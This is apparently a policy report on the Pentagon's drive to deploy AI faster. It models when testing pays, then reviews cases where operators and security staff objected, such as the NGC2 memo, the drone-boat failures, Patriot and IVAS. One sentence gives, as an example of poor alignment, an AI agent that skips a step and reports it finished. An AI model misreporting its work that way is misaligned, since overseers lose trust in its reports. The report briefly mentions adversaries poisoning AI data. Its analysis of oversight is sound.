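GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined the complaint that testers delay programs. Of 454 programs that the Pentagon's test office oversaw from 2010 to 2014, service officials could name only 42 with significant disputes over testing. GAO studied ten of the disputes closely and found that the test office had valid concerns in all ten, and that only a few considerably affected cost or schedule. Still, resolving two of them added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs, and service officials thought some of the tests went beyond what was necessary. These figures are old and don't show how much time undisputed tests took.

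The board's power to waive rules has not guaranteed speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its lead AI projects, six months after it created the board, and has not disclosed their status, so the cause of the delay is unknown. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that waivers can't make up for the department's shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and capacity to evaluate AI, which limit how widely it can adopt the technology.

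### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what its makers or users intend. A planning agent that skips a step and reports it as finished is badly aligned in this sense. But officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices, in which case the sentence would mean only that a commander shouldn't wait for every signature. Hegseth may also have been thinking of suppliers' values, since he complained in the same memo about models with ideological "tuning".

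The researchers' meaning seems the most likely in a passage about deploying AI. It is also the hardest to accept for every system, because a targeting tool that misunderstands its instructions can kill people, while a missing signature may do no harm. Trump's June memorandum is more precise. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, its standard for assurance includes AI that holds up outside expected conditions and can be steered to the commander's intent.

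Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* interprets the January memo as measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That goes a little too far, because the memo also requires measures of mission impact. But Hegseth did apply his claim about risk to the whole department, without distinguishing between systems.

### Comparing the cost of a test with the cost of waiting

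A simple model shows when speed justifies fielding a system before it is fully tested. Suppose a new system brings a benefit b for each month in use. Testing takes t months and costs c. The system has a serious defect with probability p, and if it does, testers have a probability q of finding the defect in time to fix it. Fielding the system with the defect causes a loss L.

Testing first costs b·t in lost benefits, plus c for the test itself. In return, it prevents the loss whenever there is a defect and the testers catch it, which is worth p·q·L on average. Testing first therefore pays when

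p·q·L > b·t + c

These numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Let b = 10, t = 3, p = 0.2, q = 0.7 and L = 400. Then the test prevents an average loss of 56, while waiting loses 30 and the test itself costs c, so the military should test first if c is less than 26. If the system is more mature and p is only 0.05, the test prevents an average loss of 14. That is less than the 30 lost by waiting, so the military should field the system at once, even if the test is free.

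Real values for p and q are hard to find. *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), covers 75 operational tests in fiscal 2015. In 48 of them, testers saw problems serious enough to hurt the office's evaluation of the system, and in 29 they found significant problems that nobody had known about. So p may be quite high for new weapons. But most of the systems tested were not AI systems, and the problems included poor reliability and bad manuals, for which L would often be modest.

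Most of the problems were known before operational testing began, and many programs had planned to fix them later. Contractors had already seen faults in one system that defends ships against missiles, but fixing them was not a high priority until operational tests showed that the ship could miss incoming cruise missiles. q counts only defects that somebody fixes, so if the program manager ignores what the testers find, q is zero and the test is a waste of time.

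Tests can lead to large improvements, but they can also miss a fatal fault. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits*, by the advocacy group POGO, credits testing with forcing the Army to improve the Bradley fighting vehicle's armor and fire protection. But the Patriot air defense system had been tested for decades when it shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot to warn about untested AI, though the case also shows the danger of relying on tests alone.

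The monthly benefit b may be smaller than advocates of speed expect. In 2014, the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an old surveillance drone that took off slowly and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. Units started leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, the captain of a US warship delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. If people don't use or trust a system, delaying it for a test gives up almost no benefit.

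The model also gives people who want speed a reason to want more testers. If the test in the first example costs 10, it is worth doing if it takes less than 4.6 months. A better-staffed test office could finish sooner, so more tests would be worth the wait. The Pentagon instead cut its test office sharply in May 2025.

### Why one rule does not fit every system

Compare a tool that drafts reports with one that proposes targets. These numbers are illustrative too.

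| | Drafting tool | Targeting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit (b) | 20 | 20 |
| Months of testing (t) | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of a serious defect (p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that testing catches it (q) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Loss if fielded with the defect (L) | 50 | 2,000 |
| Average loss prevented (p·q·L) | 15 | 280 |
| Benefit lost by waiting (b·t) | 60 | 60 |
| Better choice | Field now | Test first if c is under 220 |

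The military should field the drafting tool first, even though it is more likely to have a defect than the targeting tool, because somebody reads the draft and can correct it. Testing everything for three months would waste 45 units on the drafting tool, plus the cost of the test, but fielding everything immediately would lose far more on the targeting tool.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) similarly conclude that a single rule for all sectors of the civilian economy is generally not enough. They also find that companies adopt a technology at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Something similar could happen in the Pentagon, where a program manager gets credit for fast deployment while others suffer the losses.

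Sorting software into these two groups once would not be enough, because its use can change. If someone uses the drafting tool to rank targets, L rises enormously, and the earlier tests are little evidence of how well it does the new job. Approval should therefore cover a particular use of a tool.

Kane and Chaudhry want provisional security approvals, followed by continuous monitoring, to become the default for AI systems that change quickly. But they would keep a separate, independent evaluation of whether the system does what its supplier claims. This distinction fits the model well, since a long security review of an outdated version has a large t and probably a small q, while a test of whether targeting software can tell a clinic from a barracks could prevent a much larger loss.

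### Fielding to a few users first

The military can also give a system to a few users while the tests continue. It might choose one battalion, allow only low-risk tasks, or require a person to check every output against another source. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments like these because they can reveal harms early enough to limit the damage. DOT&E has found new problems at a higher rate in early operational tests than in the main test that follows, so it makes sense to involve typical users early.

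In the first example, suppose a tenth of the users get the system during the three months of testing. They gain 3 of the 30 units that everyone would otherwise lose by waiting. If losses shrink in proportion to the number of users, the trial adds an average loss of 8 (a tenth of 0.2 × 400), which is more than the gain. But if the users' reports also raise the chance of catching a defect from 0.7 to 0.8, that prevents an average loss of 8, and the trial comes out 3 units ahead. Limited fielding is therefore worth much more if somebody collects the reports and acts on them. Hegseth asked for feedback from operators "within days not years", which would suit such trials.

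Losses don't always shrink with the number of users, though. A single team with a bad targeting tool can still destroy a clinic. It is safer to run such a tool on real data while analysts work as usual, and compare the results before anyone acts on the tool's proposals. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has made a similar comparison. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time as of 2024, and human analysts 84 percent. Maven has changed a great deal since then, so it may have caught up with or overtaken the analysts, but there are no newer public figures.

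A trial also needs a rule for expanding or ending it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator who doesn't know what a developer may learn about a technology's harms and benefits. It recommends limits on use that change as the regulator's beliefs change. A military using this approach might expand a drone's use from one battalion to a brigade if its record is good, and return it to the test range if it isn't. The Army had no such rule for the Shadow and kept pairing it with Apaches until 2025. Steckler thinks field testing by users may be enough for cheap systems with narrow capabilities, but he wants closer scrutiny of systems that carry out complex operations.

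### The 30-day deadline for new models

Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new AI models leaves about one month for testing after public release. In the first example, suppose a one-month test would catch a defect with probability 0.3. It would prevent an average loss of 24, but the delay would cause a loss of 10, so the test would be worth doing if it cost less than 14 to run. Two more months of testing would prevent a further average loss of 32 and add a loss of 20 from delay. If those two months cost less than 12 to run, the deadline would force testers to stop too early.

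Most new models replace an older one that already works, so the monthly benefit b is only the improvement over the old model. If b is 2 instead of 10, waiting three months gives up only 6 units of benefit, a loss small enough to justify testing even when the chance of a defect is 0.05. Frequent updates are therefore often a poor reason to skip tests. The exception is an update that repairs a dangerous fault in the old model, because b may then be very large.

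Hegseth argued that models are improving so quickly that the department can't work with versions that are "months or years old". *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) suggests that companies in a similar position may do better to run more pilots and delay full deployment, because what they install today may soon be obsolete. But in the paper's model, immediate deployment is better if the system is modular enough that the company can easily swap parts. Hegseth did order program managers to insist on modular systems, so his position is more consistent than it first appears. Modular design makes a bad model easier to remove, but only after someone notices the problem.

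Testers may be able to start before the 30 days begin. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* describes an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This would help if military testers had access, but The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes the order as voluntary. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Trump's June memorandum also dropped the previous administration's multi-layered reviews before deployment, so the remaining tests matter more.

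### What changes in a war

In a war, more people may die each month that a useful system is delayed, so b can rise sharply. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. If b triples to 30 in the first example, waiting three months causes a loss of 90 and prevents an average loss of only 56, so the military should field the system or find a much shorter test. If b triples for the targeting tool in the table, waiting causes a loss of 180 but prevents a loss of 280, so the military should still test first if the test costs less than 100.

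War can also raise p and L. An enemy looks for faults, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt the data that AI depends on and to exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. The pace of war makes errors harder to catch. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces used Maven and Anthropic's AI model Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which a US strike also hit a school in Minab. At that speed, a single software fault could affect many targets before anyone noticed it.

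The United States has rushed equipment into wars before, sometimes with terrible results. In Vietnam, marines had to rely on M-16 rifles that often failed. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and the military lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. The military may still have been right not to wait for a better engine, since a longer war might have killed more people, but the losses show that L can be very large even when the hurry is justified.

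In the January memo, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". That is sensible for a counter-drone system that troops may need next month, but not for software that writes job descriptions, because no one will die if it arrives a month late. Steckler expects that even in a total war, commanders would refuse equipment that put their own forces at unacceptable risk, and would probably choose large numbers of simpler systems instead. He also argues that what the military has built, tested and trained with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during one. Waiting for a test usually does the least harm in peacetime, so that is the best time to do the long tests.

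## What do operators and technical staff object to, and what became of their objections?

Some objectors are operators who use an AI system and don't trust its answers. Others are engineers, testers or security officials who have documented a particular fault. Written objections are easier to trace, because people can check later whether the fault was real and whether anyone fixed it. But several of the cases below are public only because someone showed a document to a reporter. When a program office accepts an objection and repairs the fault, there is usually no news story, so these cases can't show how often objections succeed.

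### What GenAI.mil users complained about

When Pentagon staff logged in on December 9, 2025, they saw a pop-up with the line "I want YOU to use AI." People in one senior Army official's office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). Others suspected a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez's *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025). These suspicions were sensible, since military staff learn to distrust unexpected links.

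The department had promised free training, but a week after the launch, users told DefenseScoop they had seen no formal training or full guide. They said the one clear rule was not to upload personal data. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit decided not to use the platform until the Pentagon told him which tasks it was for. He said he didn't feel forced to use it, despite Hegseth's instruction. Most of the people interviewed wanted to stay anonymous because they had no permission to talk to the press and feared retaliation.

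The most specific complaint was about accuracy. By default, the platform's version of Gemini seemed to draw on stored copies of web pages, which a defense official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context." Older military chatbots drew on documents that a unit had chosen. The department had advertised almost the same feature, answers grounded in Google Search, as what makes the chatbot reliable. Both views make some sense, since web pages help with the population of a city, but a mechanic who asks for a helicopter's torque setting needs the current manual, and a web page about a civilian version could be worse than no answer. Users can switch the feature off, but the official doubted that a beginner would know to look for the option.

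Others asked where their prompts went, who could read them, and whether the companies would train new models on them. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran, warned that people paste in planning details and internal emails to get better answers. He has a commercial interest, since he runs a company that makes AI for the military, but several service members had the same worry.

Troops also wondered whether a sergeant should use the chatbot to fill in the risk assessment for a day at the rifle range, or to analyze the weather before a drone flight, and who would be to blame if it introduced a mistake and someone got hurt. A rule that allows AI for paperwork and restricts it in combat would not have helped them, because a risk assessment is paperwork that keeps people from getting shot.

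The office in charge of GenAI.mil did not answer detailed questions before DefenseScoop published, but some answers came later. Training began, although few users had signed up by June 2026. On August 31 the Pentagon announced that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it to train models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The announcement addressed one concern about one of the chatbots, more than eight months after users raised it. The individual refusals had no visible effect on adoption.

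### Where operators want more AI

Some of the angriest users wanted a better chatbot. "People are furious that it brings less capability than NIPRGPT," the defense official said of GenAI.mil, which was replacing that Air Force tool. But a senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had given him. An infantry corporal used it to write standard procedures for his company, and it covered points he hadn't thought of. He still checked everything, and he did not want his officers to let AI make decisions for them, because he was also relying on human judgment to get him home to his family.

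A researcher named Probasco told Fox News that, before the launch, staff were probably using AI on their home computers, against the rules. If she is right, delaying the official platform until every rule was ready would have left more military information in commercial chatbots. This is a good argument for launching early, though the Pentagon could have done so and still provided a two-page guide.

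Special operations troops want AI mostly to save time. Their command's top acquisition official said AI should reduce "the cognitive workload on mundane tasks," AP reported in May 2026. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, told Congress that his troops had used AI in the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a secret version within seconds, so that drone operators on the ground could receive it. This is very useful if a drone operator would otherwise get a warning an hour late, but the task isn't mundane, because a source may die if the software leaves in a detail that identifies them.

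According to a case study that AP cites, the 18th Airborne Corps used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. The corps had also measured how often the AI system, Maven, misidentified objects, and found it much less accurate than human analysts.

### An admiral's warning, and what officers think

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said at a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. But he can imagine AI deciding what to hit, provided that people are confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend." No weapon does that every time, so he presumably meant a high level of confidence, which would require testing.

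When AP asked the Pentagon about Bradley's remarks, an anonymous official replied that the aim was to help troops identify targets more quickly and so speed up strikes. This barely addressed Bradley's point, which was about hitting the right target. But no one was obliged to respond to a conference speech, and Bradley had not asked for any particular system to be stopped or changed.

Many officers may share his position. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who surveyed students at the Army and Naval war colleges, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that officers can support adopting AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. His respondents were experienced officers judging hypothetical systems before GenAI.mil existed, so the result may not hold for a young soldier with a tablet. But it suggests that a commander who complies with an order to adopt AI may have doubts that never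 appear in a usage report.

### The Army's command-and-control memo

The best-documented objection concerns Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network of radios, computers, shared data and applications meant to show commanders where everyone is and help them act on that information. The Army used to have separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace, which exchanged data badly. In July 2025 it gave the weapons company Anduril a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies as partners. Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks later.

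On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo about the prototype's security. Chiulli was the prototype's authorizing official and chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025).

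Chiulli's first finding was that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or job, so a supply clerk could read classified intelligence. The second was that the system kept no log of what users did, so nobody would find out if the clerk copied the intelligence. The third was that the platform hosted other companies' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that nobody had yet assessed. Many of these may have been harmless, as the results of automated scans often are.

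Together, these faults made it likely that an enemy could get in and stay in unnoticed, and Chiulli concluded that the Army must treat the system as "very high risk." An intruder in this network, which passes targets to howitzers, could read the position of every friendly unit or, worse, change it. Chiulli attributed the faults to "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight," according to *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau, 2025).

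The rush continued, and on September 16, eleven days after the memo, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division were firing howitzers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the first exercise with the prototype. A security fault was unlikely to hurt anyone there, because they were on a training range and crews with the old equipment worked beside them. It is still unclear which of Chiulli's findings the companies had dealt with by then.

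### How the companies and the Army answered

The memo leaked at the beginning of October, and Palantir's shares fell 7.5 percent that Friday. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may well be true, but it addresses little of the memo, because Chiulli was writing about the whole system and about other companies' applications.

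Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave a more useful explanation. He said the company had simply turned on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype had lacked, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025). This is plausible for access controls and activity logs, which a mature product would normally include. It can't explain the flaws in other companies' code, and it leaves open why a system for classified data went to the Army with those features off. Luckey thought whoever leaked the memo had acted in bad faith.

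Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army and the companies had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. He described Chiulli's memo as part of a process that helped with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities," according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

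The Army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, disagreed. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said that month. He wanted people to raise such concerns in a discussion, and he described documenting "our grievances" as an old practice that the Army had to fix. Obadal had been a senior director at Anduril until his appointment. He had promised to give up his shares (Minadeo, *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks*, 2025) and had told senators that he was recused from matters that personally and substantially involved his old employer (Breaking Defense, 2025). He may have meant his remark as a general comment on Army habits, but a security official who had just criticized an Anduril product could easily have taken it personally.

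Obadal had a point that a conversation can be faster. If the logs are switched off, a phone call to the right engineer might get them switched on the same afternoon, while a memo can sit in an inbox for a week. But Chiulli could have made the call and also written the memo. A conversation leaves nothing to read for the next authorizing official, an auditor, or a commander who wants to know what was wrong with the system his troops are about to receive. Without a written record, it is also much easier to say later that nobody raised the problem.

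### What changed by 2026

Many of the security measures that Army officials described in 2026 correspond to Chiulli's findings. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that the Army has excluded companies that couldn't meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defenses alongside the tests. By Chiulli's account, the Army could not see what was happening inside the platform a year earlier, but during recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while people investigated.

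Most of this evidence comes from the people in charge of the program, and it covers applications better than users. It doesn't show whether the supply clerk can still open the intelligence files, or whether the system would record it. Some security work may also have been slow. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026, in which the testers reported good progress but postponed a review of the system's vulnerabilities until future events.

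A draft of the 2026 defense act would have withheld half of the program's development money until Congress had enough proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Meanwhile the program grew. In March 2026 the Army awarded Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and in June it chose the company to lead the data layer for the whole network, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival version in Hawaii, now helps install Anduril's. In July the Army declared the system "ready to scale." The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough," according to U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). His argument matches Hegseth's almost word for word. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four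 corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

Chiulli's objection apparently got the faults repaired quickly. As far as outsiders can see, it did not slow the program, but Chiulli is not known to have asked for a pause, and a long one would have achieved little if the repairs are as good as the Army says. The prototype needed Chiulli's approval as authorizing official, which is an advantage most objectors lack. A sergeant who noticed the same missing logs could only have reported them.

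There are now fewer people in Chiulli's position. In April 2026, Garciga said the Army had cut the number of officials who authorize work at the network level to "maybe seven" and had given commanders more authority over their own parts of the network (Federal News Network, *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026*, 2026). A small group may be more consistent and better informed, but it will have a lot to read because the program has more than 60 suppliers.

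### What soldiers said about the same system

About 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tried out NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Many found the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI applications useful. They also said that equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications left out data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, which their commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, mentioned as a basic way to cope with the heat.

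One complaint had already led to a redesign. An earlier version of the tablet software required troops to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the companies for a change, and soldiers can now log in once while other security controls run in the background. After troops took commercial kits into mud and forest during earlier trials of a related Army network, the Army also included stronger, waterproof versions in its list of improvements, GAO reported.

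These objections were easy to accept because a faster login and a dry radio help the program move faster. It is harder to tell what happened to complaints that might have slowed it down. General Christopher LaNeve, one of the Army's top officers, promised to "walk away" from anything that didn't perform as advertised, and officials said some hardware and redundant applications might be dropped, but they didn't say which ones.

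Some soldiers in the desert kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets, even though their division had been testing the system for most of a year. The next units will get less time to prepare, as the Army's program chief, Joe Welch, acknowledged in DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026). He argued that the Army can't neglect its readiness for war to train on new equipment. The commander of I Corps, which is next in line, was not worried because he had worked alongside the test units. The system may also be easier to learn by now, but it would be wise for the next units to keep whiteboards as a backup too.

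It also matters when the Army hears about a fault. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost over $1 billion, according to GAO, and most of the money requested for the network in fiscal 2026 was for hardware. If the Army learns that a radio overheats when only one division has it, it can choose a different radio, but after equipping eight divisions it will probably have to keep the radio and work around the fault.

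### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off California. More than a dozen of them, all relying on Anduril's Lattice software, rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, where other vessels in the exercise could have hit them. Personnel worked through the night and finished towing them to shore at nine the next morning.

In the routine report after the exercise, four sailors warned of continuous security and safety violations and said that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. Such comments are unusual in this kind of report. The Wall Street Journal published parts of the report in November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts the Journal's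 article.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a blog post quoted in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, Anduril wrote, "We do fail … a lot." The company said its difficulties were typical of weapons development and did not point to underlying flaws in its technology, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

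The sailors had written that Anduril gave them wrong guidance and that the next exercise could kill someone. Anduril is right that tests should produce failures, and a boat that stops off California is much better than one that stops in the Taiwan Strait, but this general defense of testing doesn't address what the sailors wrote. A log of the configuration before and after the exercise might have addressed it.

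Two more accidents happened that summer. In one, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. He survived and declined medical attention. In the other, in July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat smashed into its side and jumped over the deck. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans, a Reuters reporter, that both accidents were caused by a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the software that steered them.

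These accidents show that the sailors' fear for people near the boats was realistic, but they don't prove that the sailors were right about Lattice. BlackSea and Saronic supplied the boats, and after the July collision the Pentagon's innovation unit suspended a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a different software supplier. The Navy began a review of the office that buys such boats because of a series of setbacks. The May exercise may have been one of them, but no one has publicly linked the review to the sailors' warning, and no public account describes what the Navy did about the configuration.

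A bad test doesn't necessarily affect a purchase either. In November 2025 an Anduril surveillance drone called Altius fell 8,000 feet to the ground during an Air Force test in Florida, and another crashed soon afterwards. On the day of the Air Force test, the Pentagon announced that it was buying more of them, for up to $50 million, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The order was part of a contract for testing and training, which makes it easier to justify, and Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests.

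Spoken warnings leave even less of a record. During an Army exercise in Germany in early 2025, a soldier's video showed another Anduril drone, a Ghost, spinning out of control and crashing near troops. In the video, an unidentified person says he had told them it would go badly. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed the problem. It is unknown who received the warning or what they thought of it.

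### Patriot, where the warnings came first

The Patriot air defense system is a much older example that used conventional automation, not modern AI. In March 2003 its software misidentified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet after the system reported a ballistic missile. The shootdowns killed three aircrew.

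John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and examined the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (Center for a New American Security, 2017), he described how the Army had automated the system heavily and then trained its crews too little to supervise it. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The Army had not adequately addressed this in the software or training, and crews learned to trust the system.

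Testers had recorded these findings and nobody had suppressed them, but they stayed in the files for years while Patriot remained in service. After the deaths, a general asked why the crews had trusted the automation so uncritically. Most of the answer was already in those files, which makes this the clearest failure of the cases here. In terms of the earlier model, testing had found the defect, but the chance that someone would fix it in time was close to zero.

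### IVAS, where soldiers' complaints changed the program

Objectors fared much better with the Army's IVAS headset. These goggles show maps, night vision and other data in front of a soldier's eyes. Microsoft was to build up to 120,000 of them under a 2021 contract worth up to about $22 billion. Soldiers disliked them in tests. Many got headaches, eyestrain or nausea, and the display's glow could give away their position at night.

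The Pentagon's inspector general warned in April 2022 that the Army might waste all the money set aside for goggles that soldiers didn't want to use. In an operational test that year, most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, and they did better with their existing equipment. Congress then refused the Army's request for about $400 million to buy more headsets but allowed $40 million to develop a better model. Microsoft redesigned the goggles to make them slimmer and easier to flip up. Anduril took over the program in 2025 and later that year signed a $159 million deal for a first prototype of the successor, according to Stone.

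Soldiers who said they felt sick were hard to contradict, and testers could count them in a way they could not have counted a missing access control. But the headaches alone didn't change the program. The complaints also went into reports that officials outside the program had to read, while Congress was deciding whether to pay for thousands more headsets.

| Who objected | In what form | Who answered | What changed |
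|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil users, 2025 | Anonymous interviews, and some refused to use it | The office in charge gave no detailed answer at the time | Training and some assurances on data came later, and use kept growing |
| Admiral Bradley, 2026 | Conference speech | An anonymous Pentagon official | No known change |
| Gabriele Chiulli, 2025 | Signed security memo, later leaked | The Army's chief information officer, Anduril and Palantir | The Army reports repairs and stricter checks, and the program expanded |
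| Soldiers and commanders testing NGC2, by 2026 | Feedback during exercises | The Army and its suppliers | A simpler login, while heat and connection problems remained in July 2026 |
| Four sailors, 2025 | Comments in a report after an exercise | The Navy and Anduril, in general terms | No publicly confirmed correction |
| Patriot testers, before 2003 | Findings from operational tests | The Army, adequately only after the shootdowns | Too little to prevent three deaths |
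| Soldiers testing IVAS, by 2022 | Complaints and symptoms recorded in tests | The Army, Microsoft and Congress | Less money for purchases, a redesign and later a successor |

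## Why do objections lose inside a chain of command?

Testers of Patriot and testers of the IVAS headset both recorded their findings, but only the IVAS findings changed the program in time. A sound objection can fail even when nobody tries to suppress it, and research on armies, NASA and people who work with computers suggests several reasons. One is deference to a machine's advice, which experimenters have tested on future Army officers. The Pentagon's AI programs provide some direct evidence on usage targets and fear of speaking up, while evidence on unequal blame, false reports and growing used to a known fault comes mostly from other fields.

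### Blame for delays and blame for accidents

It is usually easy to tell who caused a delay. If a security official holds up a drone for six weeks, the program manager knows whom to call, and the delay appears in the next monthly report. If the drone goes out with a rare fault, probably nothing happens for a year. By then the official and the manager may both have new jobs, and an investigation will spread the blame among everyone who built, tested, approved and flew the drone.

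The earlier comparison between testing and waiting shows how much this could matter. For the targeting tool, testing prevented an average loss of 280 units, and waiting gave up 60. If the test costs 20, the military should clearly run it. But suppose the program manager takes all the blame for the delay and the cost, and only a share s of the blame for an accident. The manager then gains from testing only if

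s·p·q·L > b·t + c

With these numbers, a manager will want to run the test only if 280s exceeds 80, which means that s, the share of the blame the manager expects, must be above about 0.29. A manager who expects a fifth of the blame will want to skip the test and will find the tester's objection unwelcome even when it is right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites several studies in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. These studies suggest that an official would fear more blame for approving a dangerous drone than for leaving troops without one. That would make the hierarchy too cautious, which is roughly what Hegseth thinks it has been. But his orders change which choice counts as an action. For example, an official has to justify refusing to give the CDAO data, but not agreeing to provide it.

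In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Major Cody Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, argues that the commander who fields an AI agent must own its failures, because the agent has no career to lose. This would stop officers from blaming their software. It would do less about program managers, who may have skipped the test but are usually not the commanders who would take the blame.

Nobody seems to have traced who took the blame for the failures of military AI so far. One can reasonably infer from the Pentagon's rules that blame falls unequally, but there is no proof that this caused any particular objection to fail.

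### When the number of users becomes the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. Under the January memo, they have a reason because future funding depends largely on measures of usage and mission impact. A unit that stops using a faulty tool looks the same in the usage figures as a unit that never tried it.

Senior officials present the number of users as a success in itself. When Michael announced 1.5 million users, he recalled that the rules on using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop (2026)). Officials' evidence of results is often an anecdote. Fortune (2026) repeats one from Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, who asked a short-staffed team to write a report for Congress with GenAI.mil. A week later the team told him it was their best report in five years. The team was judging its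 own work, and nobody seems to have asked Congress for its opinion of the report.

Nichols welcomes the number of users, writing that "the adoption really is great." But he objects to the word "use" on the Pentagon's recruiting-style poster, because he thinks officers should command AI agents as they command people. His proposal would also produce better figures, because he wants the Pentagon to count its agents as it counts other forces and record who has authority over them, which missions they have qualified for and how ready they are. A commander could then check whether an agent had passed a test for the job at hand.

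He also gives a good reason to test agents on particular tasks. In trials by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An average score would hide that failure, and a count of logins would reveal even less.

Military results are hard to measure, even for people who want to measure them. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out that a company can put a price on each programming problem an AI solves. But military planners have to weigh the risk to troops against the mission while the intelligence keeps changing.

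In November 2026 the head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said that an agent built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another had cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). These results are real, but they measure only time. The 15-hour version is an improvement only if it still catches the intrusions the 100-hour version caught.

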